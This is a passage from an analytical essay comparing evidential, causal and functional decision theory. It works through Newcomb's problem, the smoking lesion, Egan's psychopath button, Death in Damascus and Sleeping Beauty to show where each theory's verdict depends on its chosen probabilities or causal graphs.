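One objection is that strong intuitions may track good reasons that we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that relying on an intuition for this reason means treating it as a prediction of what we would find after more thought, so we need grounds to trust it. We often discover easily stated reasons soon after we notice an intuition, which gives us feedback. We have had much less feedback about reasons that take years to articulate. He would accept well-designed studies showing that such intuitions are reliable, but he knows of no such track record, and he puts the burden of proof on people who rely on them.

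The reply is convincing for problems about lesions and predictors, where nobody has had the chance to learn from mistakes. It is less convincing against intuitions about ordinary correlations. People get plenty of feedback on whether turning a barometer needle by hand brings a storm. The intuition that the needle would no longer predict storms if someone moved it by hand is a judgement about probability, and experience supports it. An evaluator may use that judgement as an input to EDT, provided it doesn't come from already knowing which act seems right.

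### Whether EDT can mean anything

Shpitser complained that if defenders may call any method of handling the HIV data "EDT", then "EDT can mean whatever you want it to mean". The complaint is correct in one sense. *Functional Decision Theory* cites Wolfgang Spohn's observation that an agent with extreme enough priors can be made to do anything under EDT, because acts with probability zero have no defined value. In the smoking lesion problem, even a moderate change in the agent's probabilities can reverse EDT's verdict.

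Defenders reply that every expected utility theory takes probabilities as inputs. Everitt and colleagues show this using an older formula by the statistician Leonard Savage, which weights each outcome by its probability under each act but doesn't specify how to obtain that probability. Using P(o | a) gives EDT and using P(o | do(a)) gives CDT, but whoever applies either theory must still supply the probabilities.

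A participant in the online discussion suggested that the two sides misunderstand each other because they expect a decision theory to start from different inputs. Some people think it should take a description of a problem and return an act, while others think it should take a finished model, with all the probabilities filled in. EDT does badly by the first standard because it has no agreed procedure for turning a story or a table of records into P(o | a and K), but given a finished model, it is as definite as its rivals.

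The complaint that EDT can mean anything an evaluator likes remains fair when evaluators choose the inputs to suit the verdict. One way to detect this is to ask whether the agent would use the same probabilities for anything else. If Coco would be 90% confident of a migraine after eating the chocolate, and would cancel his evening plans, EDT must use 90% as the probability of a migraine given that he eats it. Fictive credences fail this test, since *Egan and Agents* tells the agent to use them for the choice at hand and keep its ordinary credences for forming beliefs. The doctor's probabilities in the HIV case pass, because they are the death rates she expects. Once the agent's beliefs are fixed, evaluators can't make EDT mean whatever they like, although they may not know what those beliefs are.

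### What causal decision theory leaves open

CDT needs a causal graph as well as probabilities, and the choice of graph can change its verdict even in Newcomb's problem. The critic who described the man in bed drew a graph with an arrow from the agent's choice back to the agent's earlier state, which the predictor had examined. With that graph, CDT recommends taking one box. Spohn reaches the same verdict without backward causation. As DiGiovanni recounts, Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to taking one box before the prediction and merely discovers this when it deliberates. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a new conclusion. But he thinks CDT would recommend taking one box if the predictor simulated the agent's thoughts, because the agent might be the simulation.

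CDT's recommendations can also depend heavily on probabilities. In Egan's button case, let q be Paul's probability of being a psychopath. With the figures above, the value CDT assigns to pressing minus the value it assigns to not pressing is 20 − 120q. Paul's dislike of being a psychopath cancels out because it counts equally on both sides. If q is 5%, CDT recommends pressing by a margin of 14. If q is 25%, as in *Egan and Agents*, CDT recommends not pressing by a margin of 10, although the paper presents the case as one where CDT gives the wrong advice.

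The verdict can also depend on when the act is evaluated. Suppose that Paul is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5% likely if he doesn't. CDT then recommends pressing as long as he thinks he is less than about 14% likely to press. Above that, his overall probability of being a psychopath, q, exceeds one in six, and CDT recommends not pressing.

Death in Damascus, where CDT always favours the city the agent doesn't expect to choose, raises the same difficulty. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death predicts perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent could believe it will go to one city while it travels to the other, keep revising its beliefs until Death arrives, stop after an arbitrary number of revisions, or settle on being 50.05% likely to stay. They add that the agent would refuse to pay $1 for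 a coin that Death can't predict, even though deciding by the coin would give it a 50% chance of survival. An EDT agent buys the coin if it can and otherwise stays.

EDT isn't always more sensitive than CDT to how a case is specified. In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, CDT needs no probabilities given the usual causal graph, because one act is better whatever the hidden fact is. In the button case and Death in Damascus, neither act is better regardless of the hidden fact, so CDT's verdict depends on the agent's beliefs about itself. The mirror case with the smoking robots, where CDT ignores what smoking reveals about a robot's type, belongs with these.

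Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, requires a graph of how mathematical facts about the agent's decision procedure affect the world. They say that finding a way to construct such graphs is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

### Verdicts that hold and verdicts that don't

Some of EDT's verdicts are the same under every reasonable answer to the checklist. A reasonable answer must fit the story, use probabilities the agent could honestly hold, and include all the agent's observations in K. If the agent already knows the hidden fact, from a scan for the lesion or a look inside the box, its priors no longer matter and EDT agrees with CDT. Every reasonable answer also has EDT recommend taking both transparent boxes after seeing the million, and paying a reliable blackmailer after receiving the letter. These verdicts would reverse only if the agent ranked policies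 in advance instead of using the formula that conditions on K.

The recommendation to take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is nearly as secure, because the threshold is only a tenth of a percentage point and Neal's condition (k) guarantees a much larger difference for a reasonably accurate predictor. The verdict still changes if the agent knows how the predictor treats similar agents, or knows itself so well that its choice gives it no new evidence.

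EDT gives no fixed verdict in the smoking lesion, chocolate and kitten cases until someone specifies what the agent can feel, and even then the verdict depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent has noticed its craving, but smoking still raises the probability it assigns to cancer by one percentage point, because of some influence it can't feel. EDT recommends smoking with the earlier stakes of 10 and 100, but abstaining with the stakes of 1 and 1,000 that Di Lavore and Román use.

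Whether EDT accepts a bet in Sleeping Beauty depends on a different item on the checklist, Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes. A thirder and a halfer who both follow EDT can disagree about the same bet. Both positions have serious defenders, so the claim "EDT accepts the bet" is incomplete without that credence.
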